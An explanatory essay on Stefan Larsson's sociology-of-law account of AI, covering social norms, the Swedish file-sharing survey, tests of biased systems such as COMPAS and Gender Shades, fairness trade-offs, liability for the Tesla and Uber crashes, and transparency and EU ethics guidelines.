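# Stefan Larsson on the socio-legal relevance of artificial intelligence

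## What sociology of law studies, and why Larsson wants it to study AI

Sociology of law, or socio-legal research, is the empirical study of how law and society shape each other. It covers informal rules as well as legislation, such as what neighbours expect of one another, how a trade settles its disputes, and which offences people commit without embarrassment. Stefan Larsson, a lawyer with doctorates in sociology of law and in spatial planning, argued in *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the discipline should also study artificial intelligence. He leads a research group called AI and Society at Lund University in Sweden. Its subjects range from public-sector decisions to mammography and social robots, according to ELLIIT, a Swedish research network in information technology.

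The article came out in a special issue of the French journal *Droit et Société* on law and algorithms. Larsson wrote an early draft during a month in 2018 at the International Institute for the Sociology of Law in Oñati, in the Basque Country. In a note for the institute, Larsson described the work there as applying the law in "these books" to AI "in practice", a play on a phrase of the American jurist Roscoe Pound. The article is a slightly odd fit for the issue. In *Les algorithmes dans le droit*, the editors, Dubois and Schoenaers (2019), promised empirical work on how algorithms enter the application of law. The other three contributions look at Dutch decision software, French appeal judges trying out a tool that shows the spread of past rulings, and Belgian bar associations building digital platforms. Larsson collected no data, and the article is about how AI affects people other than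 practising lawyers, who hardly appear in it.

### Rules that nobody enacted

A social norm is an expectation about behaviour that a group shares and upholds informally. Larsson credits three early writers with treating such norms as something researchers can observe and measure.

In 1895, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim described "social facts" as ways of acting and thinking that individuals find already in place and that press on them from outside. People who wear black to a funeral, for example, did not invent the custom, but they would feel its pressure if they broke it. Eugen Ehrlich, a professor of Roman law in Czernowitz, on the edge of the Austro-Hungarian Empire, used the term "living law" for the informal rules that order life in a community, whether or not any statute contains them. He looked for these rules in the documents people drew up for their own dealings and by directly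 observing commerce and daily life. In a 1910 essay, Pound distinguished law in books, the rules as written, from law in action, the rules as they work in practice.

These ideas overlap less than Larsson's sentence implies. In Pound's essay, which a French journal republished as *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2022), law in action means chiefly what courts do with statutes that have become too harsh or out of date. Ehrlich's living law doesn't depend on courts. Larsson knew of the difference. In *Sociology of Law in a Digital Society* (2013), he passes on the legal scholar David Nelken's observation that Pound, late in life, admitted to having turned living law into a somewhat different concept. For AI, the two ideas lead to different kinds of research, and Larsson wants both. Someone following Pound would ask how officials and companies apply the rules about AI, while someone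 following Ehrlich would ask what unwritten rules a system learns from people's behaviour.

The fourth writer is Leon Petrazycki, a Polish jurist who worked in St Petersburg and Warsaw in the early 1900s. He distinguished positive law, which rests on an outside authority such as a statute or a custom, from intuitive law, which is a person's own conviction about what people owe each other. He also distinguished official law, which the state backs, from unofficial law, which it does not. The rules of a chess club, for example, are positive and unofficial. Larsson takes from Petrazycki the idea that norms are informal, bound to a context, and plural. A system that learns from people therefore learns some people's norms and not others', and groups disagree about nudity, sexuality, free speech and even how to drive.

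In 2013, Larsson explained that he drew on classic authors from about a century earlier because they were writing during industrialisation, when daily life changed much faster than legal texts did. The Austrian jurist Karl Renner, for instance, asked how the law of property and contract could keep its wording while the economy around it changed beyond recognition. Larsson thinks digital networks have put law in a similar position.

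### Measuring a norm

Before turning to AI, Larsson and Måns Svensson, a sociologist of law at Lund, studied a case where the written law and the informal rule clearly differed. Sharing copyrighted films and music online without permission was already illegal in Sweden, but rights holders could rarely find out who was doing it. From 1 April 2009, a new law, IPRED, let them ask a court to make internet providers identify suspects. For *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe*, Svensson and Larsson (2012) surveyed 1,047 Swedish internet users aged 15 to 25 a few months before that date, and a new sample of 1,047 six months after it.

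They first reworded the legal ban as a norm that a friend or parent might hold: one should not engage in illegal file sharing of music and movies. They then asked about nine kinds of people: mother, father, other close relatives, partner, friends, internet acquaintances, teachers or bosses, neighbours, and casual acquaintances. For each, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much that person minded their downloading (*n*) and how much that person's opinion counted when they decided whether to download (*m*). The strength of the norm is *n* × *m* / 7, and a result of 1 or less counts as no norm. For example, a mother who minds as much as possible but whose opinion counts for nothing scores 7 × 1 / 7 = 1.

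| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Never download illegally | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Download illegally every day | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| How much others mind (average *n*) | 1.92 | 2.27 |
| How much their opinion counts (average *m*) | 2.39 | 2.56 |

Multiplying the averages gives about 0.66 before the law and 0.83 after it, both below the floor. Even the respondents who never shared files reported a norm strength of only 1.04, so something other than social pressure was keeping them from sharing. Svensson had earlier used the same scale on traffic rules and found 3.76 for speed limits, 4.38 for seat belts and 4.80 for drink-driving. Online copyright therefore had much less social backing than the speed limit, which people routinely break, and nobody could have learned this from the statute alone.

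The study's other conclusion, that the law changed behaviour but not norms, is less well supported. After the law, all nine kinds of people minded a little more, and their opinions counted a little more. Svensson and Larsson report that these rises were not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.580). But an ordinary t-test on just the nine averages from each survey gives the same two figures, which suggests that they compared eighteen averages rather than the answers of some two thousand respondents. A test that weak could easily miss a real shift. The share who thought file sharing wrong simply because it was illegal also rose, from 24.0% to 30.1%, which Svensson and Larsson do count as significant.

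They attributed the drop in downloading to fear of punishment. The share who expected copyright enforcement laws to stop them or others rose from 28.5% to 38.1%, which is consistent with that explanation. But a switch to legal streaming, which was growing fast in Sweden at the time, could also explain the drop, and the survey had no comparison group that could separate the two. Three years later, The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012) reported on a new study by the same pair, which found that file sharing had soon recovered and that neither the sharers nor the people around them thought they were doing anything wrong. The social norm against file sharing was therefore still weak, though the 2009 surveys may have missed a small change in it.

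### The case for studying AI

Larsson begins the 2019 argument with how common AI already is. Software that learns from data helps set hotel and flight prices, ranks search results, selects news and assesses borrowers, so it now affects much of people's work, finances and knowledge. It learns patterns from examples, called training data, and much of that data records human conduct, including prejudice. Larsson calls the result normative mirroring. Developers therefore have to choose whether a system should reproduce the world as it is or as someone would prefer it to be, which raises the question of who gets to decide. They can't settle this by technical means alone. Leaving the data unchanged is also a choice, because the system will then carry existing patterns into new decisions. Larsson concludes that if designing AI means choosing between norms, the people who design it need knowledge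 of norms.

The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute. Larsson limits the claim about choice to applications that deal with human values and social structures; software that looks for cracks in turbine blades raises few dilemmas about either. The last step is the weakest, because an empirical discipline can establish which norms a group holds and how firmly, but not whether a system *ought* to follow them. Larsson asks "which norms should apply?" when communities contradict each other, and leaves the question open.

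Larsson divides the subject into three questions. The fairness question is which social norms learning systems reproduce or strengthen. The accountability question is how to assign responsibility as systems act with more autonomy. The transparency question is whose interests are at stake in making AI explainable, and how society should supervise it. The division comes from computer science, which already had a research field called "fairness, accountability and transparency".

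Larsson defines AI broadly, mostly by listing techniques: machine learning, natural language processing, image recognition, neural networks and deep learning. The list gives a lawyer no way to tell where AI ends and ordinary software begins. He deliberately sets aside superintelligence, the hypothetical machine that surpasses human beings and might escape their control. He focuses instead on applied AI, the kind in everyday use, because legislators had begun to argue about it. This has the advantage that his argument doesn't depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become.

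### Code as law, and what the code leaves out

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999, before the present wave of AI, that "code is law". In his view, legislation, markets, social norms and architecture (the way a place is built) all regulate behaviour, and online the architecture is code. Legislators can forbid an action and courts can punish it afterwards, but a program can make it impossible or compulsory.

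Larsson had already applied this to BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, in 2013. Anyone who downloads with it also uploads to others, so its programmer had in effect written a duty to share into the software. Another case is Google, which announced in August 2012 that sites with many copyright removal notices would appear lower in its search results, however popular they were. No legislature had voted on this change, which affected what a great many people could find.

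In both cases a person decided on a rule and wrote it down in code. With machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure for finding patterns, and the system arrives at its working rule by running that procedure on data. Here Larsson adds what he calls "an additional layer" to Lessig. Suppose two banks run the same program, one on loan records from a rich district and the other on records from a poor one. They may end up with quite different rules for who gets credit, and an inspector would find neither rule by reading the shared program. Larsson thinks Lessig's question about what values emerge from the code still stands. Answering it now also requires examining the data and the system's actual decisions.

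Dubois and Schoenaers make a similar distinction more clearly in their introduction, drawing on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt. Regulation by code uses explicit "if this, then that" instructions, as when a surveillance system flags a traveller who puts down a suitcase and walks on. Regulation by data uses predictions that software infers from correlations in large datasets. In regulation by data, a norm is a statistical regularity, which is quite different from an expectation that someone holds.

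Håkan Hydén, a sociologist of law at Lund whose work on norms Svensson and Larsson had used, separates two kinds of normativity in *AI, Norms, Big Data, and the Law* (2021). The first is the algorithm as a technical instruction. The second consists of the consequences for society once people use it, which he calls "algo norms". He compares this to criminal law, where knowing when a judge should send someone to prison is different from knowing what imprisonment does to the offender, the victim and society. In Hydén's scheme, ordinary social norms start from what people want and value, then draw on knowledge, and finally run up against what existing systems allow. Algo norms start from new technical knowledge, which produces systems that then change what people want. In his view, this makes unelected engineers "our new norm setters".

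So Larsson is mostly interested in the norms that enter a system with its data, while Hydén is interested in those that arise from its use. Hydén's version covers effects that no designer intended and no training set contains, but it stretches the word "norm". In the file-sharing study, a norm was an expectation that respondents felt from people around them and could report. Hydén writes that algo norms can be so seductive that users do not notice how information is being filtered for them. Svensson and Larsson's questionnaire would not detect a pressure that nobody notices, and it may be clearer to call such a pressure an effect. Whatever one calls it, Hydén does say that the outcome of any given design is an empirical question.

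### What the discipline adds

Many people were already studying biased and opaque AI before Larsson's article. Most of the article's examples of bias come from computer scientists, and one of the best known comes from journalists. Scholars of gender and of technology had argued for years that designers build their own assumptions into machines. A reader could fairly ask what is left for sociology of law to do.

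The article closes with a call for multidisciplinary research. Larsson says ethics, law and social science should be working partners in AI development and not "a superficial layer" on top of computer science, and he blames some notorious applications on too narrow a set of skills. This is a good reason to involve several disciplines, but it doesn't really explain why sociology of law should be one of them.

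Larsson wrote *Towards a Socio-Legal Robotics* (Larsson, Liinason and colleagues, 2023) with a gender scholar, a roboticist and others. It distinguishes two faults that people call "biased data". A dataset may leave people out, as when a collection of faces contains few dark-skinned women, and then collecting more faces helps. Or a dataset may describe an unfair society quite accurately. If a firm has favoured men for thirty years, adding another ten years of its hiring records makes the data more complete but no fairer. Someone has to decide whether the old pattern should continue.

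Law matters here because legislators have often already decided which norms should prevail. Discrimination law, for example, exists to overrule norms that many people held and some still hold. A sociologist of law can compare what the law requires with what the people concerned expect of one another, and see which of the two the system is following. The 2023 article gives an example of why this matters. Robot designers often aim for acceptance, and a robot that picks up a group's manners may be accepted more readily. In a misogynistic group, a robot could gain acceptance by being misogynistic, and a designer who measured only acceptance would count that as a success.

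In such a case, a computer scientist can measure the error rates and a gender scholar can recognise the stereotype, so sociology of law adds fairly little beyond comparing formal rules with informal norms and some practice in measuring those norms. Larsson, drawing on his legal training, adds that principles are ineffective without a process for applying them. Courts and supervisory authorities have long experience of applying general principles to individual cases, which the people who write AI ethics guidelines mostly lack.

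This is a reasonable answer, but the 2019 and 2023 articles don't yet put it into practice. Neither surveys people about the expectations they sense from those around them concerning, say, a credit-scoring system, or compares the answers with the statute, as the file-sharing study did for copyright. Larsson's later survey on recruitment comes closer. *Sociology of Law for Human-Robot Interaction* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2026), an entry for an encyclopedia of the field, cites the 2019 article as the work that took up AI's socio-legal relevance and describes social robots as still needing more socio-legal scrutiny.

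## Tests of biased systems and the claim that AI mirrors society

Normative mirroring is a claim about how real systems behave. Larsson supports it with four tests that other people ran between 2014 and 2018, on photographs, job advertisements, faces and criminal risk scores. The figures below describe systems of that period, not current ones. Larsson's summaries, each only a sentence or two long, are mostly fair, but the studies fit the idea of a mirror less well than the summaries suggest.

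### Photographs of cooks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied software that describes photographs. One of their two collections, imSitu, labels images from the web with an activity and the person doing it, such as "cooking" and "woman". For each of 212 activities, they calculated what share of the people doing it were men, first in the training images and then in the model's descriptions of new images. They assumed that the new images had the same mix of men and women as the training images, so any change in that share would come from the model.

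Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training images but 16% of those in the model's descriptions. Women therefore outnumbered men by two to one in the images and by about five to one in the descriptions.

This could happen if the software can identify the cook's gender in half of the photographs and has to guess in the rest. Guessing "woman" is right two times in three, so a program trained to be right as often as possible will guess it every time. It will then label 83.5% of the cooks as women (33.5% from the photographs where it can identify the gender and 50% from guesses), which is almost exactly what the study found. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation for cooking, but they note that in simpler tasks a program trained only for accuracy learns to pick the more common label.

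Cooking is an unusually strong case of amplification. The average shift across activities was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The average shift was larger (7.2 points) for activities in which one gender already made up at least 70% of the people. The model also identified the activity and the roles in it correctly only about 24% of the time, so it had to guess more often than a more accurate model would.

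Larsson writes that the databases showed women in the kitchen and men out hunting, and that the resulting application reinforced the pattern. He is right about the reinforcement, but the hunting example seems to be his own, since the heavily male activities that Zhao and colleagues name are driving, shooting and coaching.

An ordinary mirror would have shown 33% male cooks. Larsson allows for this by writing of the mirror's "reproducing as well as amplifying abilities", which is accurate but makes the comparison to a mirror much weaker. The difference between reproducing and amplifying matters because engineers can reduce amplification without deciding what the gender ratio among cooks should be. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's descriptions across the whole set of images to bring each activity's gender ratio within 5 points of the ratio in the training data. On the test images, this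 cut the average amplification by 40.5%, while accuracy only fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. Because their target was the ratio in the training data, anyone who objects to the 33% needs a different target and would have to argue for it on other grounds.

### Job advertisements and faces

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) simulated users with 1,000 automated browsers. They set the gender in Google's advertising settings to male for half the browsers and female for the other half, then sent them all to the same 100 employment websites. The browsers then collected the ads that Google showed them on the *Times of India* site. Ads from a coaching service for people seeking jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the "men" and 318 times to the "women".

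Larsson reports this as a gender bias that brought well-paid job offers to men more often than to women. The ads were for coaching, so "job offers" is slightly inaccurate. He also omits that this was the only one of five gender experiments with a statistically significant result. When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, the coaching ads had almost disappeared. The remaining 48 all went to "men", but they were too few to prove anything.

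A bigger problem with using this study as evidence of mirroring is that Datta and colleagues could see which ads appeared but not why. They say they can't assign responsibility to Google, the advertiser or anyone else. The coaching firm may have asked for a male audience, in which case the skew would come from a person's decision and not from anything the software learned from society.

The fourth test, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), covered three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. In Larsson's summary, the systems misclassified dark-skinned women most often and made far fewer mistakes with white men. This is clearly unfair, but it is an unusual kind of mirroring, because society has no norm that dark-skinned women look like men. Larsson and colleagues cite the study when they warn that face recognition trained on unrepresentative data may work worse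 for the groups missing from it.

### A score for reoffending

COMPAS is a risk score that the American company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions don't cover race, but they include whether a parent ever went to jail and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". Tim Brennan, a founder of the company, told ProPublica for its article *Machine Bias* (2016) that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that "accuracy goes down" if they are omitted.

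ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk. Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

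| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. When ProPublica adjusted for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

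Larsson summarises the two kinds of error correctly but leaves out the last row of the table, on which the company's defence depended. In a footnote, he also says the case deals with "the automation of court decisions". This is an overstatement, because judges saw the score and then decided for themselves.

### What is wrong with the data?

Larsson's distinction between data that leave people out and data that accurately describe an unfair society works well for faces, where more photographs of dark-skinned women should help. It is harder to apply to the images of cooks, because women may in fact do two-thirds of the cooking, or people may be more likely to photograph women cooking and post the pictures online. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their images with a survey of households, and Larsson says only that such a database "might" be descriptively correct.

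Reoffending is even harder to measure, because the data record arrests, not offences. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017), a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, arrest records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Such data misrepresent society, and more of the same data would repeat the error, so Larsson's remedy for unrepresentative data works only if someone collects the new data differently.

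Researchers can find out which fault a dataset has only by measuring society in some other way, for example by asking people about offences that never led to an arrest. Sociologists of law have the methods for this, and it is a more specific job than Larsson gives them in his 2019 article.

Data are also only one way for norms to get into a machine. In their 2023 framework for social robots, Larsson and colleagues list three: design, datasets and personalisation. Design covers what the makers build in, such as a voice assistant's female voice and submissive manner. Personalisation covers what a system picks up from a single user. Their example is a chatbot that adapts to someone who self-harms. Any response it gives will imply some view of what is good for that person.

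The framework lists places to look but doesn't predict what anyone will find there. It does help sort the four tests. The COMPAS questionnaire is a matter of design, because somebody decided to ask about a parent's time in jail. The coaching ads belong with personalisation, whoever was responsible, because they depended on a user's gender setting. The photographs best fit mirroring in the strict sense, where a system picks up a pattern that nobody chose to put there.

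Larsson (2025) kept the term normative mirroring and all three parts of the framework in *Norms and adaptive technologies*, the slides for a symposium talk, and added that personalisation is "understudied". Larsson and colleagues had already extended the argument to language models, citing a study that found gender stereotypes in stories written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

### Can a developer be neutral?

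Larsson argues that developers have no neutral position because leaving the data alone is also a choice. The COMPAS dispute provides a much better argument for this claim, but the 2019 article doesn't use it.

Northpointe replied to ProPublica that its COMPAS scores were equally predictive for both groups. About the same share of Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend. Chouldechova calls this standard "predictive parity" and agrees that COMPAS met it. ProPublica had applied a different standard, that people who do not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly labeled higher-risk, whatever their race. Both standards sound reasonable, but Chouldechova showed that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

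Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both groups.

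| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (so that 60% reoffend) | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 160 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The score is equally predictive for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in the first group who don't reoffend are 50% more likely than those in the second to be wrongly labelled as future reoffenders. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, because the second group has fewer reoffenders and therefore fewer wrong labels, which are spread over more people who don't reoffend.

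Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. They set three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so going back to human judgement would not avoid the conflict.

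These results prove that somebody has to choose between standards of fairness, but not that ProPublica or Northpointe chose correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice. The results also don't account for the whole gap in Broward County. With the county's base rates of 51% and 39%, the example above gives false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. The real gap was 21 points, because COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

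According to Chouldechova, keeping the scores equally predictive for both groups while lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would make the score miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Letting the scores predict slightly better for one group than for the other, for instance by setting different cut-offs, leaves much more room to balance the errors, and she thinks this may be preferable in some cases. But it could also mean treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

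The choice depends partly on how bad one thinks it is to detain someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who would. Chouldechova cites estimates that the second mistake costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as the first. More data might narrow that range, but people would still disagree about how much a month of someone's liberty is worth.

So Larsson is right about neutrality, at least for imperfect predictions about groups with different base rates. But some results are wrong by almost anyone's standard, such as a model identifying 16% of cooks as male when 33% are. Larsson also writes that developers will have to take positions they would prefer to avoid. Somebody does have to choose, but a legislature or a court could set the standard for a risk score and leave the company to meet it.

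### Whose norms?

The same error can also have different consequences depending on how a score is used. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are meant to direct help to the people who most need it. A false positive then gives someone an unnecessary place in a programme, which is wasteful but much less serious than unnecessary imprisonment. This supports Larsson's point that context matters, because nobody can judge a system's fairness from its error rates without knowing what people use it for.

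Larsson also had in mind platforms with billions of users, whose communities hold contradictory norms. Even designing a test for bias involves choosing between norms. Zhao and colleagues counted only men and women, as perceived by the people labelling the images, a simplification they acknowledged. Larsson and colleagues quote Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, on going through airport security, where staff offered a search by a man or a woman and did not accept "neither" as an answer. A security system could work equally well for men and women, and so pass a test like Zhao's, but still have no category for Costanza-Chock.

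AI researchers often describe their goal as "alignment", which means getting a system to act according to human values or intentions. Larsson and colleagues object that the phrase "human values" hides the difficulty of deciding whose values count. They write that choosing which values to align is "far from a consensual, democratic or neutral process". The groups with the least say in building a system are likely to have the least say in this choice too. Larsson and colleagues suggest involving the people a system affects and asking who profits from it, but they don't claim to have solved the problem or say how to settle disagreements between those people. In the 2025 slides, Larsson still asks who decides, and by what standards.

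## Legal and policy analysis: who answers for an AI system and who can inspect it

When a biased or faulty system harms someone, a court or an authority has to decide who should answer for it. Larsson points out in the 2019 article that the law assigns responsibility partly according to what people intended, what they expected and what they knew about the risks. With a learning system, that knowledge may be spread across several organisations.

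Suppose a data broker sells old loan records, a developer trains a credit-scoring model on them, and a bank uses the model to turn down an applicant. The model has learned a pattern that lowers the scores of people from her neighbourhood. The broker sold accurate records, the developer never wrote a rule about neighbourhoods, and the bank saw only a score. Nobody intended to discriminate, and each party had only part of the information needed to see the risk. This is an accountability gap, because the applicant can't readily hold anyone responsible for the harm.

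Part of the gap is a lack of evidence. European discrimination law can hold the bank responsible without proof of intent if the pattern disadvantages, say, an ethnic minority, but the applicant would first have to discover the pattern. Larsson similarly says that laws against discrimination and unfair marketing already cover many uses of AI, and that the difficulty is often discovering the problem.

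He also asks whether software can "understand" things and have "intentions", and expects the question to matter in court. It matters less under product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took care. The gap is therefore probably smaller when a machine injures someone than when software makes an unfair decision.

### Who answered for the car crashes

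Larsson mentions two fatal crashes but doesn't discuss their legal outcomes. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Larsson lists this among accidents with "autonomous vehicles", but Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and Brown was supposed to be watching the road. The American road-safety regulator closed its investigation in 2017 without finding a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't decide legal liability, blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also said Tesla's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. The Florida authorities charged the lorry driver with a traffic violation, and no court ruled on Tesla's part in the crash.

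In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and Uber had supervised its operators poorly. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

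A federal jury in Miami was the first of these bodies to make a manufacturer pay. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

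The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending that summer. Several outside groups have asked the appeals court to side with Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if calculated on Tesla's share of the compensation.

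Tesla has settled other cases. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports a settlement over a 2023 death in Arizona. According to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026), the company also settled a case over a fatal collision with a parked fire truck, which avoided a jury trial about Elon Musk's marketing claims. A settlement may compensate a family, but no court then publicly decides who was responsible.

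On this evidence, courts have shifted the responsibility gap more than they have closed it. In all three crashes, a person was supposed to be watching, and investigators, prosecutors or jurors put much or most of the blame on that person. It is easier to identify someone who was looking at a phone than to blame anyone in particular for a company's decision about how long a driver may look away, or about which pedestrians the software should expect. The Miami jury came closest to closing the gap because it judged the product as well as the driver, without needing to decide whether the software understood anything. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash and may not survive the appeal. These cases also leave open what a court would do about a car with nobody at the wheel.

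Larsson's other example is online platforms, where the old question of how far an intermediary should answer for its users' posts now also involves automated ranking and moderation. When Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about what Facebook spreads, he repeatedly offered AI as a tool against hate speech and fake news. Critics replied that Facebook's own automated optimisation had helped to spread such material. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their systems. It still generally protects a platform from liability for illegal posts that it doesn't know about, so liability here also depends largely on knowledge.

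### Seven aspects of transparency

Larsson treats transparency together with accountability because it is hard to assign responsibility without knowing what happened. Computer scientists were already working on explainable AI, which aims to make a model's outputs understandable to people. Larsson puts this last in a list of seven aspects. Some of the examples below are his, and others are illustrations.

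| Aspect | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietorship | Companies treat software and data as business secrets | The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula for scoring defendants secret |
| Avoiding abuse | People who know how a system works can cheat it | Slight disclosures about Twitter's trending topics helped people flood them with bots |
| Literacy | Assessing an algorithm takes skills that most people lack | A consumer agency obtains a company's code but employs nobody who can read it |
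| Concepts and metaphors | The words in an explanation affect how people judge the system | A judge may be more lenient towards a file-sharing site described as a noticeboard than as a shop |
| Data ecosystems | Personal data pass through many companies | Many firms take part in the automated auction for a single online advertisement |
| Personalised outcomes | Each user sees only their own results | A woman who never sees an advertisement can't tell that men are seeing it |
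| Explainability | Even researchers may be unable to say how a model reached a result | A model predicts loan defaults well, but its developers can't explain one refusal |

The first two are reasons to keep a system closed. A company that publishes its model may give competitors what its investors paid for, and a bank that publishes its fraud checks tells fraudsters how to pass them. Larsson also mentions organ matching, where a clinic that knew the exact ranking rules might describe its patients in ways that moved them up the list. He therefore wants society to weigh the interests for each kind of application and choose an appropriate degree of transparency, which may be well short of full transparency.

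This is sensible, but Larsson doesn't say how the weighing should be done or who should do it. He also makes the conflict look harder than it is, because both reasons count against *publishing* a system but much less against letting an authority inspect it in confidence. A regulator bound by secrecy can study a fraud check without helping fraudsters. Larsson does want supervisory authorities to develop methods for finding discriminatory patterns, and with personalised services they may be the only ones who can see enough people's results to find them.

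In his 2025 slides, Larsson reduced the seven aspects to four: explainable AI, communication, literacy, and law as a trade-off. He also drew on computer scientist Tim Miller's work on how people understand explanations. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they focus on a few causes rather than every probability. A rejected borrower may want to know what would have changed the decision, and a full list of the model's 400 variables would not help her much.

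Larsson accepts that transparency doesn't solve everything. He cites *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system is different from being able to hold it to account. The ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see a system will understand it and can then change it. But a company can hide the important facts in a mass of disclosures, the system may change after the inspection, and those who discover a harm may have no power to stop it. Ananny and Crawford want to examine the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the inside of the algorithm.

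The Uber crash supports them. Investigators reconstructed the software's last seconds in detail and published their findings, but only the operator faced criminal charges. People can also sometimes challenge a system without seeing inside it. ProPublica's reporters started the dispute over COMPAS without having its formula.

### Ethics guidelines and their critics

While courts were dealing with the first crashes, governments and companies were mostly writing principles. In *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, Larsson (2020) studied the guidelines that a 52-member expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. He also cites a survey that found 84 such documents worldwide, in which transparency was the most common principle.

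The EU group said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but its guidelines did not deal with lawfulness. Yet its seven requirements include privacy and non-discrimination, which binding EU law already covered. Larsson found that it was often unclear how such guidelines were meant to fit with existing law and how to put them into practice.

These were the principles without processes that Larsson had called "ineffectual" in 2019. A guideline may state that a credit-scoring system should be fair, but a legal process also settles who can complain, who investigates, what counts as evidence and what happens to a company that loses. The EU group took a step towards such a process with a checklist for companies, which more than 350 organisations tested before the final version appeared in July 2020. But companies use the checklist to assess themselves, which is much weaker scrutiny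 than a court would provide.

Other critics thought the weakness was deliberate. Larsson reports that the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argued that companies like ethics guidelines because nobody can enforce them, and that writing them helps companies avoid binding laws. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU group, called the process "ethics washing". He wrote that industry representatives and their allies had softened draft bans on uses such as autonomous weapons.

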